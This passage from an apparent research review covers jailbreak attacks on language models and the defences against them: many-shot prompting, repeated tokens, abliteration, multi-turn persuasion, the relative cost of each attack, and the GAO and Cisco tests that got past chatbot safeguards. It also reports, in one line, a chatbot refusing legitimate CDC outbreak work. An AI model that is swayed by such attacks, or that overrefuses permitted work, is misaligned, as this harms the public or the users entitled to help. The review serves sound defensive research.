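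Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affect ordinary use, but they called for such tests. A model that reads a warning before every question might refuse harmless ones more often. The researchers also used the same attack with and without the warnings, so the 2% doesn't measure how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

They didn't test the opening and closing warnings separately either, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the closing one mattered more. SafeEnd adds one demonstration to the prompt, a request for help getting around security checks followed by a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time with this demonstration at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's final request. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that later examples have more influence.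 It may also explain why 20 refusals at the start of a prompt did so little to protect Claude.

SafeEnd had these results against many-shot attacks that used requests from the HarmBench collection:

| Model | Attack success rate without SafeEnd | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

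The two commercial models resisted most of these attacks without SafeEnd, so it had fewer left to prevent. Chen and colleagues say the prompts contained 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they report 22.0% for Qwen at 32 demonstrations and 39.5% at 256. The middle column may therefore show the highest rate at any length, at least for the two open models. With SafeEnd, the rate stayed at about 4% or less in all four models they tested with up to 256 demonstrations.

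The measured side effects were small. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test. On another test, Qwen's rate of unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. The added text took about 0.05 seconds to process.

The theory behind SafeEnd is less convincing than its results. Chen and colleagues argue that the added refusal reverses the shift that harmful demonstrations cause in the final request's hidden state. The causal mask rules this out, because the refusal comes after the request and can only affect later tokens, including the response. The model may instead be continuing the most recent example it has seen.

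Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that develop over several messages, one of which adapts to the model's replies. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both to 0.0% on all four models and both collections of requests. An automated judge produced these scores, and a result this clean is worth checking by hand. An attack that adapts to a model's replies is also not necessarily planned around a known defence, and Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

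### Training on longer attacks

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tried targeted training, which raised the intercept of the power law but left its slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with Llama 3.1 8B by combining two measures. The first, input sanitisation, searches any text the user submits and removes the markers that separate user turns from assistant turns. An attacker then has to invent substitute markers, and the model may not recognise the result as a conversation.

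The second measure is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that contained between 8 and 65 demonstrations of harmful answers or insults and ended in a proper response. Half of these prompts used invented markers. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, included to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

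Ackerman and Panickssery then tested the model on three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults, with 100 attacks on each. They used 48 demonstrations per prompt, or 28 for the third set. According to one of their two automated judges, the model responded appropriately in these shares of cases:

| Test set | Original model | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
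| Harmful requests 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation alone was enough on harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because such a small model can't interpret unfamiliar markers, so larger models may benefit less. In the 2024 tests on Claude 2.0, changing the markers didn't weaken the attack, which supports this suspicion.

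Fine-tuning also changed the slope. With sanitisation in place, adding demonstrations made the original model more likely to give a bad response on all four test sets. After fine-tuning, this happened only on the first set, where the slope was about 40% flatter. On the other three, the bad response became slightly less likely as demonstrations were added. The intercept moved much less, and on two sets it did not rise.

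Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data. Another possible reason is that Anil and colleagues tested on longer prompts than they had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery did not. Their result therefore shows that training can flatten the slope over the prompt lengths it covers, but not that the protection extends to longer prompts.

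Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first test set at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of that length. But Kim and colleagues used prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens with the same model, so an attack of the projected length would fit. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose.

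The side effects were mostly mild. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did just as well on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. The second result is some evidence that a model can resist many-shot attacks without getting worse at in-context learning, although it comes from a single artificial task. But in long everyday conversations, one judge preferred the original model's replies in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix this.

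They also tried steering the model's hidden states, but this either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted normal processing. Another version of the fine-tuning trained the model to predict the harmful replies in the demonstrations too. This flattened the slope effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the behaviour it was supposed to resist.

This is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who adapts. The attacker used invented markers to get around the sanitisation, but the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the fine-tuning.

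Other training methods have been less effective and had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods designed for attacks spread over several messages rather than for many-shot prompts specifically. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9.0% to 28.0% on one test. These figures come from the designers of a competing defence. The choice of training method may also matter, since preference optimisation appeared to make OLMo less easily swayed by harmless examples.

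### Models that don't need attention sinks

A developer can also change the attention mechanism itself, so that heads no longer need a sink for the attention they can't use. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head another way to contribute almost nothing. A gate multiplies the head's output $Y$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

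Here $X$ is the hidden state of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If a head's output is 14.2 and the gate is 0.01, only 0.142 reaches the rest of the model, so where the head attended has little effect.

In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Processing took less than 2% longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

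*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, also has gates. The paper's experiments failed to reproduce the reduction in sinks, but they used models of only about a million parameters, which are too small to cast much doubt on the original result.

A second design adds a learned number $b$ to the denominator of the softmax. Su and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS and another model, MiMo-V2-Flash, use it:

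$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{b + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

In the earlier example of "the cat sat", the exponentials for "sat" add up to 11.107. If $b$ is 100, the three weights shrink from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.067, 0.024 and 0.009. The other 90% of the attention goes to no token, so the head doesn't need a real token as a sink.

Developers have to build both designs into a model before training, whereas Yona and colleagues could apply their neuron patch to finished models. Neither design began as a security measure, and neither seems to have been tested against repeated tokens yet. The repeated-token experiments by Kiya and colleagues used standard models, as did those in *Attention Needs to Focus*, even though that paper proposes its own modified softmax.

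The formulas suggest that these designs would solve only part of the problem. If a model forms no sinks, a repeated word can't draw extra attention by being treated as the first token, but a long run of copies would still dilute the attention to everything else. In the earlier example of 10 prefix tokens and 1,000 copies with equal scores, the prefix got about 1.0% of the attention. With all scores at 0 and $b = 100$, it gets 10/1,110, or 0.9%. A gate doesn't change these weights because it acts only after the softmax.

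The two designs might still fail in different ways. A gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, so the argument behind the convergence theorem still applies, and the last copy in a long run would come to resemble the same word with no context. With the learned term, a word on its own would get only 1/101 of the attention in this example, while 1,000 copies together would get about 90%. The attention outputs for one copy and for 1,000 would therefore be very different, so the model might not reset in the way that Nasr and colleagues suspected ChatGPT did.

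In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmful demonstrations hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B, which has the learned term. These results can't establish whether the term was responsible, because OpenAI's training also differed from that of the other models. A fair test would compare two models trained the same way, one with the term and one without.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also place classifiers around the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that span several messages, distinguishes defences that screen or rewrite a prompt from those that check the response and replace it if necessary. A product can use both kinds.

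Long prompts are a problem mainly for classifiers that screen the input. In the LongGuard experiments, classifiers missed far more unsafe passages when long harmless text surrounded them than when copies of the passage filled the same space. A many-shot prompt is more like the repeated copies because it contains harmful material throughout, so a classifier is more likely to notice it. An output classifier that reads only the response avoids the problem of length, but it may not recognise leaked training data, since a copied news article or someone's address doesn't look dangerous.

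Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, tested two ways of screening prompts. In one, a small guard model labels each prompt as safe, controversial or unsafe. The system blocks unsafe prompts and attaches a short risk report to the others, which the main model reads before the request. In the other, a larger model investigates the prompt in several steps, using tools such as pattern searches and specialised classifiers, and writes a longer report. These were the attack success rates on Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the investigator:

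| Type of attack | No defence | Guard model | Investigating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request dressed up with citations | 82% | 20% | 7% |
| Disguised request that the model reconstructs | 98% | 67% | 1% |
| Story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% |
| Story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% |
| Automated attack on the model's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% |

The investigating model did better against every attack, but both methods performed poorly against attacks spread over several messages. With GPT-OSS-20B as the investigator, the success rate of the attack on the model's reasoning fell to 27%, but that of the disguised request rose from 1% to 15%. These rates count responses without signs of a refusal, and those responses were usually less harmful than before.

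None of the five attacks was a many-shot prompt, so the results bear only indirectly on repetition. The investigation's slow, multi-step analysis is also a practical obstacle, and Xu and colleagues warn against using it on every request. They ran the same attacks with and without the defences, so these figures don't measure how the defences perform against an attacker who plans around the screening.

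Monitoring the whole conversation might help with attacks that can't be detected from any single message. Johnson and Huo found that undesirable content tends to carry forward in real conversations, so a monitor that tracked the share of such content could raise an alarm before a conversation got worse. It would have less time to react to a standard many-shot prompt, which arrives all at once.

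## 2026: How well safety training withstands simple attacks

A defence that fails against an expert may still stop most people, so it matters how difficult an attack is to carry out. That depends on the knowledge an attacker needs, the access they need to the model, and the effort and money each attempt takes. An attack can require little of one and a lot of another. A low-sophistication attack requires little expertise, no optimisation and no access to the model's weights.

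### What repetition costs an attacker

The table rates each kind of repetition on these requirements. For contrast, the last row covers adversarial suffixes, which a program finds by searching a huge number of token combinations.

| Attack | Knowledge | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | Very low | An ordinary chat window | Very low |
| One passage repeated | Low | A chat window that accepts long messages | Low |
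| Many different demonstrations | Low for the method, higher for the harmful answers | Usually the programming interface | Moderate to high |
| Optimised suffix | High | Usually the weights of an open model | High to find, very low to copy |

Repeating a word is one of the simplest possible attacks, and it cost Nasr and colleagues little money. Recognising memorised passages among the nonsense was harder. An attacker without their index of web text would have had to search the web for each output, and might not have been able to tell a real phone number from an invented one.

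Many-shot prompts are simple in concept but can take a lot of work to write. The longest ones that Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests had nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 53,000 words. Writing the 205 answers by hand at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Running such a prompt is cheap by comparison, at 21 cents per attempt or $21 for a hundred, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens.

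A model that doesn't refuse can write the answers instead. Dai and Patel got theirs from an "abliterated" version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose refusals somebody had suppressed by altering the model itself. This makes the prompt easy to produce, but it also weakens the reason for the attack, because a person who can run such a model could ask it the harmful question directly. The attack is worth the trouble only if the target can answer something that the helper model can't, and then the helper can't write good examples on that subject.

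Finding an adversarial suffix takes programming skill and computing power, but copying a published one takes seconds. Publishing a sophisticated attack can therefore make it simple for others to use until developers train against it or block it.

### The argument that safety training is shallow

If a list of examples can undo safety training, the training may never have gone very deep. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Jailbroken*, which traces jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. Generalisation is mismatched when a model can process a kind of text that its safety training never covered. Attacks based on these two ideas worked on every request in a set taken from the developers'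 own safety tests of GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. *Jailbroken* concludes that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

Many-shot prompts fit both descriptions. Continuing the pattern in such a prompt conflicts with refusing, and in 2024 these prompts were probably much longer than most prompts used in safety training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave "shallow" a more exact meaning in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took harmful answers and measured, token by token, how much safety training had changed the model's predictions. At position $k$ of an answer, the measure is

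$$D_k = \sum_t p_{\text{trained}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(t)}{p_{\text{base}}(t)},$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token $t$ with and without the training, after reading the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If training raises the probability of the refusing token from 0.10 to 0.95, $D_k$ is about 2.0. If training raises it only to 0.12, $D_k$ is about 0.002. Qi and colleagues found large values of $D_k$ at the first few tokens of an answer and much smaller ones after that. So once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as an untrained model would.

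Two experiments supported this reading. A base model looked almost as safe as a safety-trained one when it was made to start its answer with a typical refusal phrase. The safety-trained model complied with harmful requests far more often if the first few words of a harmful answer were already written for it.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, and $s$ the probability that the model turns back to refusing after a compliant opening. The probability of a harmful answer is then

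$$(1-r)(1-s).$$

With $r = 0.99$ and $s = 0.05$, the model gives a harmful answer about 1% of the time and looks safe. If a prompt lowers $r$ to 0.5, that rate rises to 47.5%. A model with the same $r$ of 0.5 but an $s$ of 0.9 would give a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

Many-shot demonstrations are full of compliant openings, so they could lower $r$ in this way. They also show the model how a harmful answer continues, and may lower $s$ as well. Protection against a forced opening might therefore not extend to a prompt with hundreds of complete answers.

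*Involuntary In-Context Learning* also argues that pattern completion is more fundamental than safety behaviour, because models are trained to continue patterns on far more data in pretraining than they see in safety training. This is plausible, but the amount of data isn't enough to predict whether a model will continue the pattern in a given prompt or follow its safety training.

### Shallow or narrow?

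Not every failure under repetition supports this argument, because the failures have different causes. Repeated-token divergence makes a model stop following even a harmless instruction, so it might disrupt any disposition, however thoroughly trained. Self-reinforcement of a repeated passage occurs in models with no safety training. Many-shot jailbreaking directly tests whether a prompt can overcome refusal, so it is the most relevant to how deep refusal goes.

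Much of the evidence also comes from small or old models. Qi and colleagues worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters, and most of the 2024 many-shot results come from Claude 2.0. Newer models resist the simplest version of the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* cites an earlier study in which ten harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate on Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, from 1% to 87%. In the paper's own tests, a few plain demonstrations never succeeded against GPT-5.4. However, a form of pattern completion that the researchers had tuned on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 24.0% of attempts on HarmBench, while direct requests never succeeded. The tuned attack never worked on six of the ten OpenAI models they surveyed.

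GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to 128 harmful demonstrations, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that examples always override training. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist such demonstrations. But it doesn't resist every kind of attack. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports on tests of open models, including GPT-OSS, in which an attacker adapted to the model's replies over several messages. The attacks succeeded least often against one of Google's models, at 25.86%, so the rate for GPT-OSS must have been at least that high. Resistance to prompts also doesn't protect a model from someone who can alter its weights, as the abliterated version shows.

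Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and forced openings became much less effective. Dai and Patel recorded refusals from Llama 3.1 8B after a copied "Answer:" label, but this is weak evidence because a neutral label doesn't commit the model to helping. The change that preference optimisation appeared to make in OLMo also supports the claim, since it is broader than learning a few opening words.

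"Narrow" may describe these results better than "shallow". GPT-OSS held up against one kind of simple attack but not another, and GPT-5.4 ignored plain demonstrations but sometimes completed a less familiar pattern. Both models seem to resist the attacks their training covered, which is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by mismatched generalisation. If training is shallow, developers should change how it works, for instance by teaching models to recover partway through an answer. Narrow training instead needs a wider range of attacks in its data, though a new attack may still get through.

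Both diagnoses can be right for the same model. Researchers could help separate them by training one model to recover from forced openings and another on many-shot prompts, then testing each on the attack it wasn't trained on. If both models resisted, that would suggest the training had changed something more general than the response to one type of attack.

### Why a model and a product can give different results

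A chatbot product may combine a safety-trained model with classifiers, usage limits and people who review suspicious accounts. If the model complies with 25% of a certain kind of attack and a classifier stops 90% of the harmful answers, the product fails on 2.5% of attempts, a tenth as often as the model alone.

The advantage shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five attempts would reduce that to about 12%. A company can therefore make its product safer by limiting attempts, without changing the model, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer faces no such limit.

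Published comparisons often mix the effects of safety training and filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including a test with common jailbreak techniques. It tests closed models through their makers' interfaces, where filters may be running, but runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. This is realistic because attackers would encounter the models this way, but a closed model's higher score could come from a better filter rather than better safety training.

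The index also concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns. It does not yet test for the disclosure of training data, the failure that the repeated word caused in ChatGPT. The accompanying list of risks includes that failure only as a subject for future versions, so a good score is not evidence that a model resists it.

### Simple attacks on recent models

Cisco, which sells AI security tools, has run some of the largest recent tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from five companies. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also carried out 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, take on a role or ask for a task in pieces.

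| Model | Success rate with single prompts | Success rate in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

A low attack success rate on single prompts therefore didn't guarantee a low rate in conversations. But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations, and Nova Lite's rate was almost 35 percentage points lower there than on single prompts. Across all 15 models, the rate in conversations varied widely by model, from 7.89% to 88.30%.

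Whether reasoning was turned on mattered nearly as much. In Grok 4.1 Fast, the attack success rate in conversations was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. This fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's first reasoning models resisted many-shot prompts well, though neither result shows that reasoning always helps. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore get a much less safe model under the same name.

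A success often means something far less serious than help with a weapon, because the single prompts worked best at getting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The table shows the share of attacks that worked. The average conversation contained almost five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher. Conley and Chang say they tested the models rather than finished products with their own instructions and filters.

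In July 2026, Cisco tested chatbots on a more dangerous subject, biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company's researchers got information on the subject from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in the May study, which covered many kinds of request, so it shouldn't be taken as the success rate for biological weapons. Getting some information on the subject is also very different from getting a usable method.

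Ordinary persuasion can also get past safety training. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes Wharton School research on whether tactics that influence people also influence models from three leading companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In a 2025 version of the study, Meincke and colleagues tested the older GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. Persuasion raised its compliance from about 33% to 72% on two requests, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a regulated drug. The method needs no technical knowledge, but GPT-4o mini was not very firmly trained to refuse these requests, since it complied with about a third of them without any persuasion.

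None of these tests isolated repetition. A long conversation builds up helpful replies, which could act like demonstrations written by the model itself, but the attacker also changes the wording, the story and the size of each request. To measure the effect of the accumulated replies, researchers would have to keep the final request fixed and vary only what came before it, as Anil and colleagues did.

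### Simple attacks on finished products

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots that the public uses: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators asked two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Every time, the requests triggered safeguards such as refusals, deleted content or a suspended account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and had an attack plan in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

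GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. This danger is different from the release of secret knowledge, and may be harder to prevent through safety training, because many of the pieces could be harmless answers on their own.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with ready-made prompts from published sources, including academic studies, but these failed on all four products. The investigators succeeded only when they improvised, basing each new message on the previous reply. Professional investigators may be better at this than the people they were pretending to be, and GAO says that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

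According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and decided that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy. OpenAI and GAO may have disagreed about what is harmful. Or a conversation may produce a dangerous result even though nearly every reply in it looks acceptable, in which case a success rate per reply will make a product seem safer than it is. Brinsa also reports that one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had ended. A suspension limits further attempts, but the user keeps any plan they already have.

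The GAO tests can't provide a success rate or a ranking. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform once and did not reveal which one produced which plan. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The tests show that a product with all its layers in place could fail against people using no special technical method, but not which layer was at fault or whether repetition played any part.

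*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later comparison from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests of four leading models, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The cost of an attack is more informative than whether it ever works, because almost any safeguard may fail eventually.

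FAR.AI's results may be consistent with GAO's finding that all four chatbots failed. FAR.AI tested newer models and required reliable help, whereas GAO needed only one plan from each product. The subjects also differed. Companies such as Anthropic have built their strongest safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, so a request about explosives or the electrical grid may have met weaker ones.

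Attackers don't need a special technique to get help from some chatbots. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which the prompts contained clues to a violent motive. Eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Tests on chatbots that refuse so rarely can't show how well refusals withstand repetition.

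Stricter safeguards would stop more of these conversations, but they also block people with good reasons to ask. Constantin reports that Claude refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The Artificial Analysis index lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests, but gives more weight to refusing harmful ones.
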